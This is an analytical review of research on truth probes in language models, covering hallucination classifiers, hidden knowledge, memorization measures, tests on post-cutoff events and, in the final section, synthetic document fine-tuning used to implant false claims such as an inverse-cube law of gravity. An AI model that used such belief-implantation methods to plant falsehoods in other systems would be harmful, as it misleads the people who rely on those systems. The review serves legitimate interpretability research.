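In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated these possibilities. They selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts, then changed the prompt. Some changes were mild, such as adding an instruction to be factual and a different example. The most extreme change began the prompt with three other questions answered wrongly. The models then got 4% to 24% of the selected questions wrong. The researchers used a linear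 classifier on the hidden state at the end of the answer to distinguish correct answers, errors despite knowledge and errors from ignorance. Its accuracy was about 50% in most settings and 60% to 70% after the wrong examples, compared with 33% for guessing.

Those scores alone don't show that the classifiers can detect errors on known questions. A classifier that identified every unknown question and guessed between the other two categories would be 67% accurate. But Simhi and colleagues also trained classifiers on known questions only, and these distinguished correct answers from errors better than chance, even when the training and test prompts differed. Similar classifiers could predict the errors at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, so some of this signal must come from something other than the answer.

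An ideal test would use questions for which the model has learned the right answer but also has a strong association with a wrong one. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) defines a similar category, in which a model consistently answers a question correctly but, when prompted differently, gives a wrong answer with high certainty. If a probe could not distinguish these errors from correct answers, missing knowledge would be a much weaker explanation for its failure.

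### Judging a statement and judging one's own answer

Cheang and colleagues tested answers that the models produced themselves, whereas most research on truth directions uses statements written by researchers. A researcher's statement can conflict with what the model retrieves, but the model's own most probable answer usually states the attribute it retrieved. Comparing the stated and retrieved attributes would then produce a match for "Chicago" as readily as for "Honolulu", so the comparison account predicts the same overlap as the recall explanation.

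The timing of the measurement matters too. The states at the subject's name come before the answer, and Cheang and colleagues' last-token analysis also concerns the end of the prompt. If their last-token probe was also applied at the end of the prompt, there was no completed statement to judge, so it measured whether the model was about to answer correctly.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, measured how much the probe's position changes the result. On TriviaQA, probes at the end of the question predicted whether the coming answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.76 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.77 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Probes on the words that gave the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", reached 0.85 and 0.83. Much of what a probe seems to detect about the answer's correctness may therefore be how well the model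 can handle the question.

In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of text with the same type of classifier. They started from a 2023 experiment in which Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network, more flexible than a linear probe, on a language model's hidden states. The false statements in that experiment were often absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Using layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, the classifier averaged 83% accuracy on that data when tested on topics absent from its training.

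Servedio and colleagues then replaced the absurd falsehoods with plausible ones. They used perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text, and kept a fact only if the true version was among the 10% of candidate sentences with the lowest perplexity. The false version's perplexity had to be less than 10% above the true version's, and was often below it. A classifier trained on these statements was still 77% accurate on average, ranging from 63% for animals to 93% for cities. One trained on the original data was 74% accurate. The datasets were small, with 116 to 674 sentences per topic, but the classifier could often reject a false statement even when the model assigned it as high a probability as the true one.

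Servedio and colleagues retrained the classifier on answers that the model wrote to TriviaQA questions, but its accuracy on such answers still fell to 59%. For OPT-6.7B, an older model, accuracy at the best layer was 58%. The choice of questions made the task unusually hard, so these results support Cheang and colleagues less strongly than they seem to. Servedio and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and kept only questions where about half were correct, so the classifier couldn't gain much by recognizing easy questions. The model also answered these questions inconsistently, so it may not have encoded a clear judgment about the answer that any probe could detect.

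Simhi and colleagues' results suggest that a detector trained on supplied answers can miss the errors a model makes itself. They trained one set of classifiers on correct answers and plausible wrong answers written by a language model, and another on each model's own correct answers and the errors it made despite knowing the right answer. When they tested both sets on the models' own answers, the first set was always less accurate. A truth probe that works on prepared sentences may therefore fail to detect a model's own errors, even if the direction it found is real.

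### Right answers that the model does not give

If hidden states tracked only how strongly the model retrieves an answer, a probe should prefer the answer that the model is most likely to produce. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested this by comparing many answers to the same question. For each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, they sampled 1,000 answers from a model and added the correct one if it hadn't appeared. They defined the model's knowledge of a fact as the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

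$$K = \frac{\text{pairs with the correct answer ranked higher}}{\text{all correct–incorrect pairs}}.$$

This score works like an AUROC within a single question, so the question's difficulty or its subject's fame can't produce a high score alone. Gekhman and colleagues compared a linear probe's rankings of answers with two other sets of rankings, one based on the probability of each answer and the other on the model's response when asked whether the answer was correct. They trained the probe mostly on questions that the model could answer, using a right and a wrong answer to each. They define hidden knowledge as the amount by which the probe's score exceeds the better of the other two scores.

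The probe had a higher $K$ for all three models and all four relations, by a relative average of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B but only 14% for Llama-3-8B. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

One example closely resembles an associated error. The question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" a probability near zero. The probe scored "Volvo Buses" at 0.47 and "BMW" at 0.02, and ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one in all eight pairs. The word "Volvo" in the question may have helped, so this case alone doesn't show that the model had stored the manufacturer.

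Orgad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct. For TriviaQA questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but occasionally gave the right one, choosing the answer with the highest probe score improved accuracy substantially. Across the kinds of question where the model had no preference for the right answer, some gains were 30 to 40 percentage points. The probes were therefore not simply giving the highest score to the model's most frequent answer.

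Hidden knowledge also has clear limits. In Gekhman and colleagues' data, choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Choosing a correct answer whenever the samples included one would have raised it to 44.3%. So for about a fifth of the questions, the samples included a correct answer but the probe scored a wrong one higher. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but in other cases a strong false association may have distorted the probe's scores as well.

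Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge may consist of stored facts that the model can recall only in the right context. Presenting "Volvo Buses" as a candidate might provide that context and trigger an association that the question alone did not. If so, the probe detects more than the retrieval that drives the model's output, but it still relies on memorized facts. The results count against the strictest recall explanation and fit the comparison account well, but they don't show that the same signal would respond to a fact the model had never stored.

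## Measuring memorization and comparing it with the truth signal

If the truth direction reflects recall, probes should work best on the facts a model has memorized most thoroughly. To test this, researchers measure memorization using text counts from the training data, the popularity of a fact's subject, the share of facts a model can complete unaided, perplexity, and the rank correlation between the model's probabilities and corpus statistics. Some of these measure how familiar the wording is, which is weak evidence of whether the model has stored the fact.

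### Counts, popularity and unaided completion

A few developers publish their training data. The OLMo models learned from an open corpus called Dolma, and the Pythia models from one called the Pile, so researchers can count how often a piece of text occurs in them. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, split each statement $s$ into its $m$ overlapping sequences of six tokens, $g_1,\dots,g_m$. With $c(g_i)$ as the number of times a sequence occurs in the corpus, the score is

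$$\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} c(g_i)\right).$$

This score measures how common a statement's wording is, but a single stock phrase can raise it a lot. A statement with one sequence that occurs 500,000 times and four that never occur has an average count of 100,000, a hundred times that of a statement whose five sequences each occur 1,000 times. Common wording also doesn't imply that the model knows the fact. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 42% of questions correctly in "global facts", which had the highest score of the 57 subjects in the MMLU benchmark of exam questions, but 84% in "world religions", which had one of the lower scores.

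Researchers usually measure how often a fact appeared in a model's training data by counting the documents that contain both its subject and its attribute. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for 1,197 facts in 12 languages. Late in OLMo-7B's training, the logarithm of the count correlated at 0.93 with the probability of correct recall.

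Frequency predicts the recall of individual facts less well. For each language, Liu and colleagues chose the cutoff that best separated recalled facts from the rest. The English cutoff was 108 documents, and it correctly predicted whether the model would recall a fact 82% of the time. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so always predicting recall would have done almost as well. In Arabic, nearly all the wrong predictions were for facts that the model recalled despite a low count, often with help from what it had learned in English. A document can also mention both names in a fact without stating the fact. For example, many documents that contain "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" don't mention his birthplace.

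Frequency also predicts whether a model represents facts linearly. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested whether one linear map per relation could take a model from a subject to its attribute, such as from France to Paris. The quality of these maps correlated at 0.82 with how often subject and attribute occurred together, and at 0.66 with the subject's frequency alone. The maps were almost perfect for relations whose pairs averaged more than about 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo-7B, or 2,000 for GPT-J. These maps are not truth directions, but a linear probe might work better on common facts for a similar reason. In one exception, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although each star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average and the linear map worked in only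 44% of cases.

When the training data is secret, researchers often use popularity instead. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced *PopQA*, a set of 14,000 questions that uses monthly Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. The correlation between the log of a subject's popularity and whether the model answered correctly ranged from about 0.1 for a small model to 0.4 for a version of GPT-3. Popularity works poorly for facts that a model can guess, such as a nationality that a person's name may suggest, or a colour, for which "red" is a reasonable guess. Models also make more of the strongly associated errors that Cheang and colleagues studied when the subject is a popular person.

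Results from newer models show further problems with this measure. *Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped entities by how many statements Wikidata has about them. From the least to the most popular group, the share of known facts that GPT-5.4 produced rose from 0.34 to 0.47, but the share of its statements that were correct fell from 0.69 to 0.62. For Llama 4 Scout, popularity made little difference to either. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models had stored rare facts only a few percentage points less often than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. Popularity may therefore be a better measure of how easily a model retrieves a fact than of whether it has stored it.

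The most direct test of memorization is to ask the model to complete the fact. Vicidomini gave models the start of a sentence, took the most probable continuation of up to eight tokens, and counted the fact as known if the right answer appeared. This can underestimate what a model knows, since it may know the answer but continue the sentence another way, or need a different prompt. Calderon and colleagues found that letting models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts the models had stored but could not recall directly. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies the first token of the answer as a hint. Because any hint narrows the options, it also tests the first tokens of equally probable wrong answers for comparison. Completion can also overstate memorization when the model guesses correctly.

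### Perplexity and rank correlation

Perplexity needs no access to the training data. If a model assigns probability $P(u_i \mid u_{<i})$ to each token $u_i$ given the tokens before it, the perplexity of a text with $N$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right).$$

A text in which every token has a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2. In a four-token text, a typo that lowers one of those probabilities to 0.005 raises the perplexity to 6.3. In a 40-token text, the same typo raises it only to 2.2. The effect of one surprising token on perplexity therefore depends on the text's length, and perplexity rises in the same way whether that token is a misspelling, a rare name or a false answer.

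Probabilities can also be a poor guide to frequency. Merullo and colleagues used the probability of the correct answer and the model's accuracy to predict how often terms occurred in the training data. Their predictions were only slightly better than always guessing the average frequency.

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, used corpus statistics differently. They matched phrases in a question with related phrases in its answer and calculated how often documents containing the first also contained the second. If 1,000 documents mention France and 300 of those mention Paris, the corpus probability of "Paris" given "France" is 0.3. They then compared the ranking of pairs by corpus probability with the ranking by the model's own probability, using Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ pairs without ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two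 ranks of pair $i$, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Suppose four pairs have corpus probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01, and the model gives them 0.90, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.10. The two rankings differ only in the order of the first two pairs, so Spearman's $\rho$ is 0.8.

Wang and colleagues call this correlation distributional memorization. For Pythia models, it exceeded 0.35 on TriviaQA, the set of factual questions that Orgad and colleagues used, but it was not significant for translation or school mathematics. Translation still improved when the corpus contained more related phrases, so more training data can help a model without making it copy the corpus.

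The correlation describes a whole set of questions and can't show whether the model has memorized a particular fact. It can also be low when memorization is complete. A model that had memorized every answer would give each one a probability close to 1, and the small remaining differences might have nothing to do with frequency. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tracked a version of the measure that predicts each token from the longest matching text in the corpus. About 89% of the matches had five tokens or fewer, so the measure mostly captured local phrasing. During Pythia's training it peaked and levelled off, while accuracy on TriviaQA kept improving.

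### Truth probes on unfamiliar wording

Haller and colleagues tested whether truth becomes harder to read from hidden states as statements look less like training data. They used ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One dataset, True-False, contains the simple statements Azaria and Mitchell used. To make the other datasets, Haller and colleagues joined questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA to right or wrong answers.

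Haller and colleagues then altered the wording in ways meant to preserve the meaning. They added one to five random typos to some statements and inserted a stray punctuation mark every 5 to 25 characters in others. They also used the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have", and translated the statements into French and Spanish with a translation program. In a separate change, they negated the statements, which reverses their truth values, and changed the labels to match.

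They trained a linear probe and a small neural network on the last token's hidden state, and retrained both for each version of the text, so a low score can't come from a probe's failure to transfer from clean to altered text. They also showed the model six examples, asked it directly whether each statement was correct, and used the probability it gave to "correct" as a score.

On the original True-False statements, all three methods reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC fell as the average perplexity of the altered versions rose. Haller and colleagues measured the decline by fitting a line to AUROC against perplexity, so a more negative slope means a faster decline. The slopes for this model were as follows.

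| Dataset | Linear probe | Neural network probe | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-False | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.42 | −0.46 | −1.25 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.87 | −0.77 | −0.78 |
| MMLU | −1.89 | −1.76 | −1.95 |

The size of these slopes is hard to interpret. Haller and colleagues call them standardized, but a regression with one predictor can't have a slope below −1 if both variables are standardized. The signs are clearer, and they are negative for most combinations of model, dataset and method.

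Gemma-3 4B is an exception because it showed no clear decline on True-False with the neural network probe, where its slope was −0.07 with a standard error of 0.07. Its linear probes had slopes of 0.00 with no error on all four datasets, probably because they failed to learn anything. At the other extreme, Llama 3.1 70B had a slope of −1.53 on True-False with the neural network probe.

Haller and colleagues checked perplexity against the six-token counts, using OLMo and its training data. Across the 12 versions of True-False, the two had a correlation of −0.69. This supports perplexity as a measure of unfamiliar wording, since typos and odd word order break up common sequences and make the text harder to predict. AUROC also fell as the counts fell, both for the neural network probe and when they asked the model.

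### Wording, comprehension and stored facts

Apart from the negations, every version of a dataset contains the same facts. Misspelling "The city of Paris is in France" doesn't change how often that fact appeared in the model's training data. The slope therefore measures how the truth signal depends on wording, not on the memorization of facts. How familiar a sentence is doesn't determine whether it states a known fact, since a well-known fact can appear in strange wording and a popular misconception can appear in a familiar sentence.

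Typos may also damage comprehension. A model can't judge a statement about a city if a misspelling stops it from recognizing the city's name. Even a small error can change how a name is split into tokens. Five random errors in a short statement may remove the information needed to tell whether it is true, in which case even a model with a perfectly general truth signal would fail.

Asking the model offers a partial check, because its answers also got worse. For Llama 3.1 8B, scores on True-False declined more steeply when Haller and colleagues asked the model than when they used a probe, as we would expect if the model often failed to understand the altered text. For the 70-billion-parameter model, however, the slope was only −0.37 for its answers, compared with −1.53 for the neural network probe. If both methods started from similar scores, the model still had information about truth that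 the probe did not detect.

The choice of layer may be one reason. Haller and colleagues picked the best layer for the original statements and used it for every altered version. A model may need more layers to process misspelled text. Retraining does not guarantee a good probe either. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself. A retrained probe's low score is therefore weaker evidence of a poor representation than Haller and colleagues suggest.

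They also looked at the MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. AUROC was higher on these, but it fell about as fast as on the full set, which shows that knowing the answer doesn't protect the signal from altered wording. The model may still have failed to understand the altered questions, because it had answered the original versions, while the probes were applied to the altered ones.

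Translation is a better test than typos because the result can be fluent text. It lowered AUROC on True-False for Llama 3.1 8B without a measurable rise in perplexity, so unfamiliar wording doesn't explain this drop. The model may have failed to retrieve in French or Spanish what it had learned in English. Liu and colleagues found large gaps of this kind between languages in OLMo. Failing to retrieve a fact would lower the score under either explanation of the truth direction, as would a machine translation error.

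Negation left both perplexity and AUROC almost unchanged when the probes were retrained. Probes trained only on affirmative sentences often fail on negated ones, but the retrained probes still detected truth there. The failures in those earlier transfer tests therefore came at least partly from the trained probes.

Haller and colleagues found that topics with familiar wording were not more robust. High-school US history had an average perplexity of 6.3 and a slope of −1.80, while electrical engineering had a perplexity of 19.3 and a slope of −0.20. They suggest that more training data may do little to make knowledge robust. But the five topics with the steepest slopes also had the five longest average statements. As the 40-token example shows, one error barely changes the perplexity of a long text, so the same loss of AUROC can produce a steeper slope. Some of the flattest slopes came from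 topics where the probe started close to chance and had little accuracy to lose, such as virology, where AUROC was 0.59 before any alteration. Comparing slopes between topics therefore doesn't show whether better-covered topics have a more robust truth signal.

### A single direction where models know fewer facts

Vicidomini (2026) related the truth signal to facts instead of wording, using small models with at most about three billion parameters. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B and pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". For each pair $i$, let $d_i$ be the hidden state at the end of the true sentence minus the one at the end of the false sentence. Vicidomini took the direction $v$ of length 1 that maximizes

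$$\sum_i (v\cdot d_i)^2.$$

Swapping the true and false sentences in a pair changes the sign of $d_i$ but not its square, so the labels only determine which end of the direction means "true". The table compares the AUROC of this dominant direction with that of a logistic regression probe, both on held-out pairs.

| Statements | Pairs | Dominant direction | Logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts the model knows | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 |
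| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 |

The gap between the two methods grows from 0.051 on the common facts to 0.062 on CounterFact. From this, Vicidomini concludes that truth is concentrated in one direction when a model knows a fact and spreads over more directions when it doesn't.

That difference of 0.011 is too small to support the conclusion. Vicidomini puts the sampling error of a single AUROC at about 0.022 with 250 pairs, and the common facts had only 45. The much larger gap in the third row probably arises because one dominant direction has to fit two very different kinds of statement, an alternative explanation that Vicidomini also gives.

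The comparison also doesn't show how many dimensions the truth signal has. A logistic probe has one weight vector, so it too scores statements along a single direction. The two methods differ in how they choose that direction, as the mass-mean and logistic probes did in the earlier toy example. A gap between their results shows that the direction with the largest differences isn't the one that best separates true statements from false ones.

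Results from 14 models do not strengthen the case. Vicidomini reports that within each model family the gap shrinks as the completion rate rises. This holds for the two Llama 3.2 models, but the Granite model with the higher completion rate (34% against 26%) has a slightly larger gap (0.150 against 0.144). The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 completed slightly fewer facts than the base version, yet its gap is much smaller (0.007 against 0.098).

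The fall in the logistic probe's score, from 0.989 to 0.854, is clearer, but 0.854 is still surprisingly high for a model that completes only 32% of the CounterFact prompts. Suppose the hidden states separate true from false perfectly for a share $k$ of the facts and contain no information about the rest. A random true statement can then outrank a random false one every time, unless both concern unknown facts, in which case the chance is one half. The highest possible AUROC is

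$$1-\frac{(1-k)^2}{2}.$$

For $k=0.32$ this is 0.77. An AUROC of 0.854 would require information about at least 46% of the facts. The hidden states therefore probably contained information about many statements that the model couldn't complete. Some of this information could come from stored facts that the prompt failed to elicit, and some from clues such as a French name in a statement about someone's native language, which would help a probe even if the model had memorized nothing about the person.

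Later in the same work, Vicidomini uses a stricter test of knowledge, keeping a relation only if its truth direction has an AUROC above 0.6. In OLMo-2-1B, 13 of 33 relations pass. The filter removes noisy directions, but because it uses probe accuracy to define knowledge, it can't be used to study the link between the two.

All of these facts require retrieval. Vicidomini also makes a prediction about arithmetic, based on pairs such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 − 2 = 4", but leaves the experiment to future work. Different models arrange the truth directions of their factual relations in similar ways, with an average agreement of 0.798 after a correction for noise. Vicidomini predicts that arithmetic will fit into this arrangement, with an agreement that is positive but below 0.798. If the arithmetic direction is unrelated to the others, the shared arrangement would be specific to stored facts. The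 threshold needs a clearer definition before the experiment is run, because 0.798 measures agreement between models, not between the truth directions of two kinds of statement.

### What a correlation can show

Both explanations predict that probes will do better on well-memorized facts, because a model can't classify a claim as true or false without information about it. Even a strong positive correlation between memorization and AUROC therefore doesn't favour either explanation.

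In Cheang and colleagues' data, a probe may only be detecting famous subjects. Doing so would not help it on Vicidomini's pairs, because each subject appears in one true and one false sentence. But popular subjects differ from obscure ones in other ways. The model may process their names more easily, and if Merullo and colleagues' result extends to truth, a linear probe may read facts about them more easily.

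A weak correlation between probe accuracy and fact frequency is also inconclusive. If a probe is almost perfect on every fact in a dataset, its accuracy can't rise much with frequency, and a poor measure of memorization can hide a real relationship. High accuracy on facts with low counts would be stronger evidence against the recall explanation, but only if the model had not learned them from differently worded text or from another language.

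Training a model on chosen facts a chosen number of times would separate the effect of frequency from the effects of popularity and wording. But the experiment would still compare memorized facts with other memorized facts, so it couldn't show which of the two explanations is right.

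## Events after the training cutoff and facts implanted by further training

A model can't have memorized events after its training cutoff, but almost any result from testing a truth probe on them would be hard to interpret. In such a test, a researcher could train the probe on familiar facts, freeze it, and apply it to statements about later events, such as "The central bank raised interest rates in March 2025", with no news articles in the prompt.

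A score near chance would not distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict an AUROC of 0.5 for statements about which the model has no information. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) labels a statement as neither true nor false for a model if the model's knowledge does not sufficiently support either the statement or its negation. An ordinary probe has only two labels, so it still scores such a statement, and the score may depend on anything that happened to correlate with truth in the probe's training data.

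A score above chance may only mean that the model guessed from base rates or plausibility, or that its training data contained the answer after all.

### Guesses and leaks

Base rates alone can produce a high AUROC. Suppose a test set has 100 statements that a bank raised interest rates, of which 80 are true, and 100 statements that it cut them, of which 20 are true. Suppose also that a probe gives every "raised" statement the same high score and every "cut" statement the same low score. A random true statement then outranks a random false one in 64% of pairs and ties with it in 32%. If ties count as half, the AUROC is 0.80, even though the probe has no information about any particular decision.

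Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, found this kind of guessing in models that could not have known the answers. They used ChronoGPT and DatedGPT, two families of small models in which each version learned only from text written before a fixed date. They gave a model a date and asked whether growth in US gross domestic product was above or below 2% in that quarter. A ChronoGPT version with a 2011 cutoff had an AUROC of 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024. They also asked whether the US central bank had raised or lowered rates on a given date, and DatedGPT versions trained only on earlier years reached 0.79 on 31 decisions. A rule that repeated the direction of the last change scored 0.54, so Arunkumar and colleagues could not tell which pattern the models had used. Rate decisions also come in runs of rises and cuts, so these 31 count as far fewer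 independent tests.

These scores came from the probabilities the models gave to the two answers. A truth probe might pick up the same patterns from hidden states, so its score on later events needs to be compared, on the same statements, with the score from a model whose training data can't include the outcomes.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) showed that the way researchers collect events can also reveal the answers. News reports mostly cover things that happened, so questions written from them often contain oddly specific details of real events. One question was whether a recall of apple juice would grow to 133,500 cases by September 2024. Paleka and colleagues trained a small classifier from 2021 on one such set of questions, without giving it any articles. It chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with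 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it reached only 55% and 59%. A truth probe could rely on similar cues if the true statements come from the news and the researchers make up the false ones.

A model can also use general knowledge to judge claims about events it doesn't know. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), researchers asked a model what it knew about 20 events and kept eight for which it reported no reliable knowledge and could recall no specific facts. They then showed it 800 false claims about those events and asked for a verdict and its basis, with options including general knowledge and resemblance to a familiar conspiracy theory. A model can reject the claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips, for example, without knowing anything about the Forum's 2024 meeting.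 If a probe scored this claim as false, we would learn nothing about how the model treats new information.

A model's answers about its own knowledge are weak evidence, however. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When asked about a meeting that year between Presidents Biden and Xi, it replied that there was no public record of one. After a system prompt stated that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October. Still, developers publish cutoffs as guidance for users, and data collected later, such as user preferences, can carry information about later events, so the model's release date is a safer boundary.

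A model's official cutoff can also be later than the last relevant documents in its training data. Arunkumar and colleagues searched the training corpus of OLMo-2 for statements and minutes from the US central bank's rate-setting committee. The last ones they found dated from 2 November 2022, about a year before the official cutoff. A researcher who trusted that cutoff would have wrongly assumed the model had read about another year of the committee's decisions.

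Verb tense may also affect a probe's results. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimates which year a model treats as the present from the verb tenses it associates with different years. Across 13 models, the estimate differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. For Falcon-RW-7B, whose data ended in early 2023, the estimate was 2021. A model may therefore assign low probability to the wording of a past-tense statement about a later year, whether the statement is true or false. If a probe responds to that low probability, it may classify all such statements as false, which would lower its accuracy without affecting how well it ranks true statements above false ones.

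### Why a decline after the cutoff proves little

Comparing a probe's AUROC on events before and after the training cutoff is another possible test. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6, for example, might suggest that the signal depends on memory. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) studied the same comparison for forecasts, where a model can score well on past events by remembering the outcomes. They proved that the scores alone can't show how much of the higher score on past events comes from memory.

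Let $m$ be a model's average squared error on events before its cutoff, and $m_0$ the error it would have made without any memory of the outcomes. The benefit from memory is

$$B = m_0 - m.$$

The researcher can measure $m$ but not $m_0$, which could be anything from $m$ to 1, so $B$ could be anything from 0 to $1-m$. If the error is 0.15 before the cutoff and 0.22 after it, the difference of 0.07 might come entirely from remembered outcomes, or it might arise because the model had more background knowledge about the earlier period. More questions make the estimate of $m$ more precise but don't narrow the range for $B$.

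Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after each model's training cutoff, then compared the earlier and later halves of the questions. Four of the five did better on the earlier half, a pattern that auditors usually read as a sign of memorized answers. None of the outcomes could have been in the training data, so the pattern probably reflects the models' better knowledge of the period just before their cutoffs.

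One remedy is to check whether error jumps suddenly at the training cutoff. Background knowledge should go out of date gradually, whereas memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff, so a jump there is a sign of memorized outcomes. Zhang and Stadie found no significant jump in five models for which a simple before-and-after comparison had suggested leakage. Another remedy is to compare the model with a similar one whose training data doesn't cover the events.

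Neither remedy would settle the dispute over truth directions. If a probe's AUROC fell abruptly at the cutoff, that would show that its earlier success depended on information from training, which both explanations predict for facts that a model can only learn from text.

### The closest tests so far

No published study appears to have set out to test a truth probe on bare statements about events after a model's cutoff, although the materials to do so exist. Besides ChronoGPT and DatedGPT, there is TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters whose training data ends in 1913. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built it along with a set of 2,344 historical events for checking what it knows and whether it is ignorant of what came later. A truth probe trained on this model's knowledge of the nineteenth century could be tested on statements about the twentieth.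 By itself, this test would measure only guessing, but it would provide a useful baseline.

In the closest experiment, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict world events. They trained probes to predict whether the model's final answer to a question would be correct. The probes reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. The model's stated confidence ranked its answers just as well (0.758), although it was often too high.

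The prompts contained news articles, so this experiment doesn't test bare statements. The model was correct 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the right answer and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. Since about 37% of its answers were correct overall, a detector that identified only whether the articles contained the right answer would have an AUROC of roughly 0.6 to 0.7. The rest of the measured AUROC might come from recognizing easy questions. The experiment also tests unseen events only if every outcome came after the end of the model's training data.

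A more useful test of later events has to supply the missing facts, either in the prompt or through further training.

### Teaching a model false facts

Synthetic document fine-tuning teaches a model a chosen claim by training it on generated documents that treat the claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how deeply models accept claims taught this way. For each claim, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true, including supporting evidence and consequences. A language model then wrote news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents set in that world. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, usually implanting one claim at a time.

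They used 24 claims in four classes, which differ in how strongly the model's existing knowledge opposes them.

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's President Assad failed in December 2024 |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV Golf league in 2022 |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs its own cracks by absorbing methane |
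| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Nothing in the training data contradicts the claims about events after the cutoff. The claims about earlier events contradict specific reports but would not be surprising if true. The subtle claims are technical falsehoods that sound reasonable at first. The egregious claims conflict with basic knowledge of science or history.

Slocum and colleagues then trained a standard truth probe on the edited model's hidden states at layer 35, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. Each question described something, such as a Colombian airline, and offered two categories, such as company and plant. The description usually reveals the category, so the model could often answer without recalling anything about the thing described. The probe also worked on the simple statements that Marks and Tegmark had compiled.

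Each test question offered two answers, one matching the implanted claim and one matching the fact it replaced. For the gravity claim, these were the inverse cube law and the inverse square law. Slocum and colleagues counted a success only if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the original answer as false. The success rate was high for most claims, and the main exceptions were among the egregious claims.

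The truth signal can therefore extend to claims the model has only just learned, and it marks false claims as true if the documents presented them that way. A general truth direction should behave this way if it encodes what the model treats as true. No direction can track the facts independently of the information the model received.

But the result doesn't separate truth from memory, because training the model on 40,000 documents about Roman concrete and methane stores the claim in its weights. The recall explanation predicts that the claim will then register like any other memorized fact. The comparison account predicts the same, since the stated answer now matches the one the model retrieves. The same problem applies to claims about events after the original cutoff once the model has been trained on them.

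For the after-cutoff claims, Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of Assad's government, and implanted versions in which they didn't happen. These false versions were often more plausible than the real events, and the model's answers tended to agree with them even before the extra training. The probe's results on these claims may therefore partly reflect plausibility. It's also unclear how false each claim was. The published summary of one describes an attack on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, which did take place, so any falsehood must lie in details that the summary omits.

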